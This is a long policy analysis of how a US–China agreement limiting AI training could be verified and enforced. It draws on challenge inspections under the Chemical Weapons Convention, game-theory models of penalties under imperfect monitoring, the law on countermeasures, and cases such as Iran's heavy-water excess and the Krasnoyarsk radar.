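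No government appears ever to have used this right. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018, American, British and French forces bombed sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) quotes the arms-control specialist Paul Walker, who asked why the United States had not sent inspectors first if it knew enough about those sites to bomb them.

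Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. One that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and seems to clear the accused, even if the accused removed the evidence the night before. The accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence to explain which building it wants to see. The accused can retaliate by demanding inspections of the accuser's own chemical plants. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) adds that such inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator, as Russia backed Syria. The lack of past requests also discourages new ones, because after almost thirty years the first would look like an extraordinary accusation rather than a way to clear up a doubt.

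Little seems to have changed in 2026. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using toxic chemicals in their war. Ukraine has invited OPCW teams to collect samples, and the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in November that Moscow expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027 over its accusations against Ukraine. Inviting experts to examine evidence is much less confrontational than demanding entry to an enemy's factory.

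The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that. It did not deter Syria. Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, but President Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. Routine inspectors had checked what Syria declared, while challenge inspections were supposed to deal with undeclared weapons. Undeclared chips would pose the same problem for an AI agreement.

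### The reference agreement's procedure

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines a period for private explanation with a version of the challenge inspection. A worried government first writes to the one it suspects, copying the Executive Council and the technical body's director-general. The suspected government must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues halved this because digital developments spread so quickly.

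If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the worried government can take the matter to the Council. The Council can ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. It can also call for a challenge inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. The host government then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, other governments may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles as they leave, so it would be hard to remove a rack of chips.

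The first stage would probably be enough for the four-percent overrun. The laboratory's government could send the hardware fault logs within five days, and the two sides could then argue about whether repeated work counts. Inspectors could visit the unregistered university cluster and count the chips.

If nobody delayed, a case could go from complaint to inspection in six days, which may still be too slow for AI. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so a member that wanted to protect a site could keep asking for another technical session without ever formally refusing.

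The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. In the earlier example, monitors raised about 109 alarms a year at 830 facilities. If half of those facilities were in one country, that country would have about 55 alarms a year, and inspectors could use challenge inspections to follow up little more than a third of them. If written explanations resolved four alarms out of five, only 11 would remain, well within the limit. So the limit works only if the private stage resolves most of the false alarms.

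A government planning to cheat might also cause harmless alarms in the spring to use up the inspection allowance, then start its secret run in the autumn. The Council can raise the limit, but only by consensus. Negotiators could prevent this tactic by reserving some inspections for the last months of the year.

### How an accused government could block its own case

The largest flaw is the Council's rule of unanimous consent, because it lets an accused member block its own case. If the United States suspected that a warehouse outside Chengdu held undeclared chips, China would have to agree to the inspection and approve the individual inspectors. If they found the chips, China would have to join in ruling that it had broken the agreement, and then consent to its own penalty. China would face the same obstacles if it suspected an American site. Every other country would resent being exposed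 to inspections that the two founders could refuse.

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Their draft instead requires every Council member to vote for an inspection before it can start, so an accused member can block it. They also compare their Council with the IAEA's board, but the board can rule against one of its own members by majority vote.

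This is because the team wants a design that both countries would accept and that limits their independence as little as possible, and neither is likely to sign away its veto over foreign inspectors on its military bases. Under the draft, the United States and China would instead each verify the other's compliance independently, using satellites, intercepted communications and other national technical means. Neither would be allowed to interfere with the other's efforts or deliberately hide activity from them.

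This is a real safeguard at declared data centres. Inspectors from both countries would already be there to approve every large run, so a challenge inspection would rarely be necessary. The veto matters most at undeclared sites, where national technical means are also weakest. A satellite can photograph a warehouse and measure its heat, but it cannot show whether the machines inside are training a model or serving customers.

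National intelligence can also be badly wrong. In 2003 American and British forces invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* reports that an American commission later judged the intelligence "dead wrong". One government's conclusion is also much less persuasive to others than an international body's finding. If the accused blocks an inspection, the accuser must either drop the matter or act on its own evidence.

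Refusing an inspection is evidence of a violation, though weaker evidence than an angry accuser will think. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a suspected site holds an illegal cluster. Suppose also that guilty governments would block an inspection 90 percent of the time, and that innocent ones would do so 30 percent of the time to protect military secrets. A refusal then raises the probability of a violation to about 43 percent, which is worrying but still less than even.

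The draft gives the accuser one other means of pressure. The Americans could withhold their approval from large Chinese runs until Beijing opened the warehouse. This would hurt honest Chinese laboratories without stopping a secret run, and China could do the same in return.

### Other ways to decide

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors propose making the decision to inspect automatic, so that governments would not make it and none would have to accuse another. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and a large enough anomaly would trigger an inspection. The proposal came out of a two-day research sprint at the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms-control research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

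This solves the political problem that has kept the chemical inspections unused, but how well it works depends on how many alarms are false. The paper leaves the trigger settings to later work. If each of the 109 alarms in the earlier example led to an inspection, the inspectors would mostly visit innocent laboratories. If a trigger needed two out of three independent monitoring layers to agree, with the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier, there would be only about eight inspections a year, five of which would find a violation. The other five violations would go unnoticed. A cheat who knew the settings could stay just below them, and a hostile intelligence service might fake an anomaly to get inspectors into a rival's data centre.

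Unlike a trigger, a neutral technical panel could use judgement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at inspection arrangements in 33 arms-control treaties. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while multilateral ones used an international body's staff in almost half of cases. The researchers think a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

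The OPCW's investigation team in Syria is the best example. In the team's report of April 2020, the organisation's secretariat formally charged a member with using chemical weapons for the first time, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. That July the organisation's council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden. Russia voted against but could not block the decision. Members later suspended Syria's voting rights. They restored those rights in July 2026, citing changed circumstances after Assad's fall, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

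Under the reference agreement, a panel inside the technical body would have less freedom. The Council can dismiss the director-general, and either member can veto the body's decisions. To be useful, the panel would need the right to send its findings to every party without permission, and its members would need fixed terms.

It would also need secure funding. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The reference agreement's regular budget would come entirely from the Council's members, so in the early years either the United States or China could cripple an investigation by paying late. Recruiting would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén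 and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Another option is reversed consensus, under which a proposal passes unless every member objects. The World Trade Organization has used this rule for dispute rulings since 1995. Before then, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Now members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, oppose it. The rule worked well for more than two decades, but appointing appeal judges still required ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A losing government can now keep a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. If AI negotiators dropped ordinary consensus for inspections,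 they would therefore have to drop it for choosing inspectors as well, or the accused government could reject every candidate.

In a council of two, reversed consensus means that either member can order an inspection of the other at any time. No intermediate voting rule would work, because the two members would tie whenever they disagreed. A larger council could use the chemical convention's rule and exclude both accuser and accused from the vote, but great powers may refuse to join a body that can outvote them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, praises the talks that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which escaped deadlock by allowing votes. The ban attracted 111 signatories, but not the United States, Russia or China, and an AI agreement would be worth little without the United States and China.

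| Rule | What starts an inspection | Who can stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (reference agreement) | Agreement of the whole Council | Any member, including the accused | Useless against a Council member that objects |
| Chemical convention | One government's request | Three-quarters of the council | Governments are afraid to ask |
| Automatic trigger | An anomaly above an agreed level | Nobody | False alarms, and sites without sensors |
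| Technical panel | A decision by independent experts | Nobody, if its members and money are secure | Governments can ignore or starve it |
| Reversed consensus | One member's request | All members together | With two members, either can harass the other |
| Annual quota | One government's request | Nobody, until the quota runs out | A cheat may wait until it does |

The quota in the last row may be the easiest for Washington and Beijing to accept, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted one. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, then 15 and later 10, and the other side had no right to refuse. Those inspections covered only sites listed in the treaty, so an AI version would also have to cover undeclared ones. But a limit on the number of inspections protects a government from harassment about as well as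 a veto does, without letting it hide a particular building. The United States and China might each get ten inspections a year by right, while still requiring consensus for penalties, where a mistake would do more harm.

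## How strong a response should be when the evidence is uncertain

Even with good inspections, governments will sometimes have to respond before they are sure a violation took place. A weak response encourages cheating, while a harsh one may punish a party that complied and provoke it to retaliate. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, helps show how strong a response should be given the quality of monitoring.

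### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the standard model, two governments choose separately each quarter whether to comply or cheat. Their choices give them these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. If they play every quarter, each can base its future conduct on what the other did, and the prospect of losing years of cooperation may outweigh a quick gain.

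The harshest strategy of this kind is permanent retaliation, in which a government complies until the other side cheats, then cheats forever. With perfect monitoring it can work well, because nobody ever has to carry out the threat. But suppose both governments comply and there is still a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each quarter. The agreement then lasts 1/0.05 = 20 quarters on average, or five years, and it is more likely than not to collapse within 14 quarters.

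If the governments wait for alarms in two consecutive quarters, the average rises to

(1 + 0.05) / 0.05² = 420 quarters,

which is 105 years. This huge improvement depends on the alarms being independent. If whatever causes one false alarm has a 50 percent chance of causing another the next quarter, the average is only 42 quarters. Waiting also gives a real cheat more time. If monitoring detects cheating in 60 percent of the quarters in which it happens, the average delay before a response rises from 1.7 quarters to 4.4. The hundred linked university clusters in the earlier example could finish a forbidden training run in twelve days.

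### Tit-for-tat and forgiveness

A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, begins by complying and then copies whatever the other side did last. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but the players in them always saw each other's moves correctly.

Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) show how a single mistake can trap two players who both use tit-for-tat. If A mistakes B's compliance for cheating, A cheats in the next quarter. B sees this as unprovoked and cheats in the quarter after that, when A has gone back to complying. They take turns cheating, each with an average payoff of 2.5 a quarter instead of 3, until another mistake either restores cooperation or makes both cheat at once. If the players are equally likely to mistake compliance for cheating and cheating for compliance, they average only 2.25 in the long run, however rare the mistakes are.

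Generous tit-for-tat shortens these echoes by forgiving some apparent violations at random. How many it can safely forgive depends on the payoffs. Let q be the share it forgives. A rival that cheats once and then returns to compliance immediately gains 5 − 3 = 2. In the next quarter it suffers retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs it 3 − 0 = 3. Cheating once does not pay if

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most 1/3.

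A rival might instead cheat every quarter, getting 5 whenever the other side forgives it and 1 whenever it does not. This is no better than steady compliance if 5q + (1 − q) ≤ 3, so q can be at most 1/2. The lower limit decides, and generous tit-for-tat forgives one apparent violation in three. For any prisoner's dilemma, the formula is

q = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P),

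where T is the payoff for cheating a party that complies, R for mutual compliance, P for mutual cheating and S for complying while the other side cheats.

The formula assumes that governments care about next quarter as much as this one. If they care only 90 percent as much about next quarter, the limit falls from a third to about a quarter. When both sides forgive a third of apparent violations, one false alarm leads on average to two acts of retaliation before cooperation resumes.

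The randomness matters because a rival can exploit predictable leniency. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. A rival that cheats every other quarter earns payoffs that alternate between 5 and 3, for an average of 4, and never faces retaliation. Waiting for two consecutive alarms has the same weakness.

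A foreign ministry is unlikely to decide at random whether to forgive a violation. It could get much the same effect by responding every time at two-thirds strength, so that each round of retaliation is a third smaller than the one before.

### How large the penalty must be

Tit-for-tat answers a violation with a similar one, but the parties to an agreement can choose a different kind of penalty and its size. According to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), the penalty only has to be at least as large as what the violator could gain. It does not have to match the harm to the victim, which may be much larger or smaller.

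With imperfect monitoring, the penalty must be larger still. Suppose cheating gains a government G, and a response costs it L. Let d be the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate. A government that complies loses fL on average to false alarms, while one that cheats can expect G − dL. Compliance pays if

−fL ≥ G − dL, which means G ≤ (d − f)L.

The smallest penalty that deters cheating is therefore G/(d − f). The table shows this penalty for a gain of 10 and the average loss to a party that always complies.

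| Detection probability | False-alarm rate | Smallest penalty that deters | Average loss to a compliant party per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 18.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 11.8 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 16.9 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 40.0 | 2.00 |

Better monitoring permits milder responses. Raising the detection probability from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the penalty needed to deter violations by about a third. Reducing false alarms hardly changes that penalty, but it does much more to protect compliant parties. If monitoring is poor, the agreement has to threaten very large penalties and will sometimes impose them on innocent parties, so governments have less reason to join.

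Strict reciprocity does not deter enough. If a response takes away only as much as the violator gained, L equals G, and the condition fails unless monitoring catches every violation and never raises a false alarm. *The GATT and Gradualism*, a study of the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, similarly finds that even without measurement errors, countries can never reach completely free trade if the only penalty for breaking a deal is that others withdraw equivalent concessions.

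Removing the gain from cheating may work better than increasing the penalty. Suppose inspectors delete the forbidden model whenever they catch a violation, and never delete a legal one. Cheating then gains 10 only if it goes undetected. If the detection probability is 0.6, the smallest additional penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 18.2 to 7.3. If it is 0.9, the penalty falls from 11.8 to 1.2. Deletion does not help if somebody has already copied the model.

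### Temporary punishment

Economists studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members secretly agree to produce less and keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce. A low price may mean that another firm has cheated, or only that customers are buying less.

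In Green and Porter's model, the firms in a cartel cooperate until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then compete normally for a fixed time before cooperating again. No firm ever cheats in the model, so every price war is a response to weak demand. The firms know this, but they still have to start the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they excused a low price whenever they believed everyone had been honest.

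An arms-control agreement run this way would lose some cooperation to errors without collapsing. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each quarter and a four-quarter suspension after every alarm, it would be in force for 20 of every 24 quarters on average, or 83 percent of the time. If retaliation were permanent, a false alarm would eventually end the agreement. Better monitoring would also help, because a shorter suspension would then be enough to deter cheating.

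Suspending an AI agreement's limits would be a poor way to apply this lesson, because a model a laboratory trained during the suspension would still exist afterwards. The penalty would have to leave the limits in place.

### Requiring more evidence

Governments can also respond less often but more severely. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) summarises his work with David Rocke on disputes over arms control and trade. They found that tit-for-tat could turn a false alarm into a spiral of retaliation. A smaller penalty is one remedy, but Downs considers it more efficient to raise the penalty and require more evidence before imposing it. Governments would require more evidence when monitoring is worse.

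Compliant parties can be much better off under a harsher penalty if governments require stronger evidence before imposing it. In the earlier example, three independent monitoring layers each have a 50 percent detection probability and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If governments respond to an alarm from any layer, a penalty of 11.8 deters a gain of 10, and a compliant party loses 0.35 per period on average. If they wait for alarms from two layers, the penalty has to be 20 to deter the same gain, but the average loss falls to 0.006 because compliant parties are almost never penalized.

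This argument has limits. A mistaken penalty of 20 may do more political damage than two mistaken penalties of 10, and a government may be reluctant to impose the larger penalty because of the harm to itself. Downs also points out that leaders who wait for more evidence can be accused of ignoring violations. Critics accused the Carter administration of this over Soviet nuclear tests. Leaders may therefore retaliate too readily, causing agreements to collapse more often than necessary.

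A government could also consider the whole record instead of only the latest quarter. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players continuously run a statistical test on each other's past moves and retaliate only once it rejects the hypothesis of compliance. With a detection probability of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, an alarm is 12 times as likely if a party is cheating as if it is complying, and a quarter without an alarm is 0.42 times as likely. Inspectors could start a score at 1 and multiply it by 12 after each alarm and by 0.42 after each quarter without one.

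If punishment requires a score of 100, a party that always complies has at most a 1 percent chance of ever being punished. Under the rule of two consecutive alarms, that party would be certain to be punished eventually. A government that cheated from the start would typically reach 100 after four or five quarters. But after ten quarters without an alarm, it would take six alarms in a row to reach 100, so a patient government could delay detection by building up a good record before it cheats. Inspectors could prevent this by never letting the score fall below 1, but they would then make more false accusations over time.

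### Whether small breaches need punishment at all

Some international lawyers think this approach exaggerates the role of punishment. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that governments usually break treaties because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack the means to comply, or because circumstances change. If so, better dispute procedures, technical help and more openness would be more effective than penalties. They also warned that retaliation for a technical breach might set off "a long echo" of further retaliation that does more damage than the breach.

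Downs and colleagues reply that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little. The SALT II treaty, for example, would have let the two superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 percent. In their 1996 model of tariff cuts, a two-period punishment can enforce a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation as cuts deepen.

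Downs later compared 50 environmental agreements and found a correlation of 0.74 between how much each had changed governments' behaviour and how strong its enforcement provisions were. Downs calls the measure of behaviour crude, and only ten of the agreements had specific sanctions or procedures for imposing them. The correlation suggests that negotiators thought demanding agreements needed enforcement, but not that the enforcement worked.

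The reference agreement requires too much to rely on goodwill. But the deterrence condition also supports the lawyers' advice for many minor violations. A laboratory that accidentally goes four percent over its limit and deletes the extra training has gained almost nothing, so it needs almost no penalty. Downs warns that governments may also claim ambiguity or incompetence to cover deliberate cheating. The response should therefore depend on what the violator could have gained, even when its excuse is plausible.

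### A gain large enough to end the game

Deterrence in the repeated game depends on there always being a next round. If one successful violation gave a country a lasting military advantage, it could ignore any later retaliation. With a gain of 1,000 instead of 10, a detection probability of 0.6 and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the penalty would have to exceed 1,800, which is hard to imagine short of war. Even if such a penalty existed, a compliant party would lose an average of 91 per period to false alarms.

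*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security features built into AI chips, suggests judging a proposed agreement by how much it would raise the first defector's chance of winning the AI race. Negotiators would try to keep that increase small instead of relying on penalties afterwards.

The economist Li Gan models a single decisive breakout during a pause in AI development. In the main example of Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country gets 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it secretly advances without the other side responding in time. If the other side does find out in time, both go back to racing and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches

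(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

A 32 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter a government from cheating, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Other countries might well refuse to accept that risk. To keep the chance of success below 10 percent, they would have to detect violations more than 90 percent of the time.

The time available to detect a breakout also shrinks during the pause, because each country keeps adding chips and could advance faster if it started cheating. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. Monitoring would then have to work about twice as fast to provide the same deterrence. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, so the 32 percent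 figure is an illustration. The model also assumes that every finding of a violation is correct. In practice, a false finding could restart the race between two countries that had both complied.

Inspectors inside laboratories could make early detection more likely. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares a secret training run in such a laboratory to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is plausible for declared sites, but it doesn't cover chips in a warehouse that inspectors don't know about.

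### Unequal parties

The simple model gives both governments the same payoffs and the same chance of being caught, but the United States and China would differ in both. Suppose monitors detect 90 percent of violations in the more open country and 60 percent in the more secretive one. Deterring the same gain of 10 would require a penalty of 11.8 for the open country and 18.2 for the secretive one. No government would sign a treaty that punished it about 50 percent more than the other party for the same offence. If both faced the higher penalty, the open country would lose more to false alarms than deterring it required. Equal access for inspectors would be easier to negotiate than unequal penalties.

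A penalty can also hurt one side more than the other. A three-month ban on large approved training runs would hurt a country with ten leading laboratories far more than a country with one. The country that is behind in AI may gain more from cheating, because it has more ground to make up. Smaller countries would have trouble seriously penalizing either power.

### Disagreement over what happened

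Tit-for-tat produces its echo because B doesn't know that A misread its move. If A had shown B the faulty reading first, B could have explained it or at least understood the retaliation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, find that misperceptions both sides know about eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict. Similarly, *Unobserved Offers Bargaining* finds that a side facing repeated aggressive claims can deter them if both sides see the same imperfect signal of what was claimed, but that deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it.

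Both results are further reasons to show the accused government an alarm before responding to it, and not to base a penalty on secret intelligence.

Even with shared data, two sides may disagree about who started a dispute. *Don't Look Back in Anger* points out that most theories of cooperation assume both sides agree on the history of their relations. When they don't, each may think the other owes it an apology and see compromise as giving in to a bully. A violator that admits its mistake can end the cycle of retaliation by accepting one penalty without responding in kind. The Soviet Union did roughly that in 1976 over the launchers it dismantled late. Accepting a penalty is much harder for a government that believes it did nothing wrong.

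In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke simulated arms races between states that communicated only through their actions. They tested seven strategies against three kinds of opponent and found that the best one depended on which kind a state thought it was facing. A persistent perceptual bias larger than the one they assumed made this kind of bargaining almost impossible.

### Cheating below the trigger

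A party that knows what triggers a response can work out how much cheating it is likely to get away with. Suppose inspectors' estimates of a training run's size have a standard deviation of 10 percent, and they raise an alarm when an estimate is 20 percent over the limit. A run exactly at the limit sets off the alarm about 2 percent of the time, and a run 10 percent over does so about 16 percent of the time. To meet the deterrence condition, the penalty for the 10 percent excess would have to be more than seven times the gain. For the larger violations in the table above, which had a detection probability of 0.6, a penalty of less than twice the gain was enough.

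Penalties that severe for every apparent 20 percent excess would be hard to justify, because many of the penalized laboratories would have complied. As with the Soviet nuclear tests, a series of runs is better evidence than one. Over 16 runs, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2.5 percent, so inspectors could raise an alarm at an average excess of 5 percent. This would catch about 98 percent of laboratories that consistently exceeded the limit by 10 percent, and falsely flag about 2 percent of those that always ran exactly at the limit.

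A cheating country could respond by spreading its excess over several companies, so inspectors would need totals for the whole country as well as for each laboratory. Averaging also would not correct a bias like the one in the Nevada formula. If the method overestimates every run by 10 percent, the 16-run average will usually make a laboratory that stayed exactly at its limit appear to have exceeded it.

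## Graduated responses and how they have worked

A graduated response starts with a mild step and goes further only if the breach continues, recurs or proves serious. Existing treaties and draft AI agreements include much the same steps, from a private question to a military strike.

| Step | Example under an AI agreement | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | One government asks another why a training run finished late | Nothing to undo |
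| Correction | The laboratory deletes the extra training or registers its chips | No, but the violator loses only what it should not have had |
| Extra monitoring | Inspectors visit a site weekly instead of monthly | Yes |
| Compensation or surrender of equipment | The violator pays for inspections or hands over chips | Yes, unless someone destroys the chips |
| Suspension of a matching obligation | The other side withholds the same kind of data | Yes for data, no for limits on training |
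| Sanctions | Governments restrict trade or freeze assets | Mostly |
| Withdrawal | A party leaves the agreement | Rarely |
| Force | A party sabotages or bombs a data centre | No |

The milder responses, up to and including the surrender of equipment, work only if the violator cooperates. A government can take the harsher ones on its own, so international law puts more conditions on them.

### What the law allows

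A government may cancel a summit, end voluntary aid or stop buying another country's goods, as long as no treaty obliges it to continue. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and a government can use them without proving that the other country breached an agreement.

A countermeasure is an act that would be illegal if it were not a response to a violation, such as withholding data that a treaty requires governments to share. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility and the accompanying commentary. The injured government must be right about who broke the obligation, and it must first ask the violator to comply, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice if delay would defeat the purpose, for example if the violator could move assets before they were frozen.

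A countermeasure must aim to restore compliance, not to punish, so it has to end once the violator complies and makes amends. It must also be reversible as far as possible. It cannot involve force, violate fundamental human rights or suspend the procedure for settling the dispute.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, but they need not equal it. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from moving its Paris passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States responded by ordering Air France to stop its flights to Los Angeles, a more economically damaging measure. A tribunal accepted the response because an important principle of American aviation policy was at stake.

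After Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. By these standards, a four-percent overrun might justify delaying approval of the laboratory's next run, but hardly a ban on all approved training in the country.

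The injured party may suspend a different obligation from the one that was broken, although a close match is easier to defend. Under an AI agreement, however, the closest match to an illegal training run would be a similar run by the injured party, which nobody could reverse. It would do better to suspend something else, such as market access or the exchange of data.

Suspending or ending the treaty itself requires a material breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines this as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The injured party to a bilateral treaty can then suspend or end it, as can the other parties to a multilateral treaty if they agree unanimously. A single party to a multilateral treaty can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. The drafters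 wrote this rule with disarmament treaties in mind.

This definition depends on how important the violated provision is and includes no explicit test of how serious the violation is. A government looking for a way out of the agreement could therefore call even the four-percent overrun a material breach, because nothing in the reference agreement is more essential than the Strict Threshold. The Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own rules on breaches, so negotiators could prevent this by setting a minimum size for a material breach.

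### Iran's heavy water

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Such reactors can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers therefore required Iran to disable its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak and to keep no more than 130 tonnes of heavy water.

Iran exceeded this limit a month after the deal took effect. According to the IAEA, inspectors had sealed 20 tonnes for export by 14 February 2016, but on 17 February they measured the stock at 130.9 tonnes. The 20 tonnes left Iran a week later. That spring the United States bought 32 tonnes for $8.6 million to help Iran stay below the limit. In *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, Rauf quotes the American energy secretary as hoping that the purchase would encourage other buyers.

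Iran's heavy-water stock rose to the limit again because its production plant kept running while the reactor meant to use the heavy water could not. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records a stock of 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, raised his concerns with Iran on 2 November, before it exceeded the limit. On 8 November the stock reached 130.1 tonnes, less than 0.1 percent over the limit.

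The next day Iran announced that it would prepare five tonnes for export, and it soon added six more. The shipment left on 19 November, and on 6 December the IAEA verified all 11 tonnes at their destination. Meanwhile, Amano (2016) told member governments in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to IAEA Board of Governors* that Iran should avoid such situations to maintain confidence in the deal. A State Department spokesman noted that Iran had not tried to hide the excess, and no government imposed a penalty.

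Critics thought this was too lenient. FDD's *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016) criticized the agency for reporting the February shipment as gone before verifying how much had left. There was also a dispute about what counted as an export. Iran sent the 11 tonnes to Oman without a buyer, but *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Iran Shipped Sensitive Material Abroad* (Murphey 2016) reported that the United States and its allies expected it to deliver the water to a foreign customer. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* included water stored abroad and put Iran's stock at 135.2 tonnes, over the limit.

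The mild response was reasonable. Without a working reactor, an extra tonne of heavy water brought Iran no closer to a bomb, and Iran corrected both excesses within weeks. Its serious breaches came only after the United States left the deal in 2018. But the deal's members could have settled in advance whether unsold water in Oman counted toward Iran's limit. A country over its limit on AI chips could raise a similar question by moving some of them to a warehouse abroad while still owning them.

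### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union deliberately broke the ABM Treaty by building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it in July 1983, roughly 800 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty forbade early-warning radars there, so Soviet officials claimed it would track satellites, which was allowed. But the radar faced northeast across Siberia and would have filled a gap in the warning of attacks by American submarines. Former Soviet officials later explained that a legal site in the far north would have been much more expensive, and that planners had known they were breaking the treaty.

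The United States increased the pressure gradually. It complained privately, then made public accusations, and in 1986 decided to give up the SALT limits. In August 1988 it threatened to declare a material breach. It also said it could not conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles while the violation continued. But it stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout.

Moscow also gave way gradually. In September 1987 it let three members of Congress visit the unfinished radar, and the next month it halted construction. It then tried to trade the radar for concessions on American radars in Greenland and Britain, which it also considered illegal. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament a month later that the radar was an open violation of the treaty, and demolition followed. The ABM Treaty survived until 2002,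 when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea.

It is hard to credit any single American step with the outcome. Four years of accusations achieved little until Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and a new missile treaty. Washington's refusal to conclude one then gave him a good reason to give up the radar. The Americans could also tolerate six years of argument because the radar never became operational, and even a working one would have done little to defend the Soviet Union without a large force of interceptor missiles.

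### New START after 2023

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required both to exchange detailed data every six months. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine prevented its inspectors from travelling.

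The State Department formally found Russia in non-compliance in January 2023. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty provided only for withdrawal. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits anyway and to continue announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

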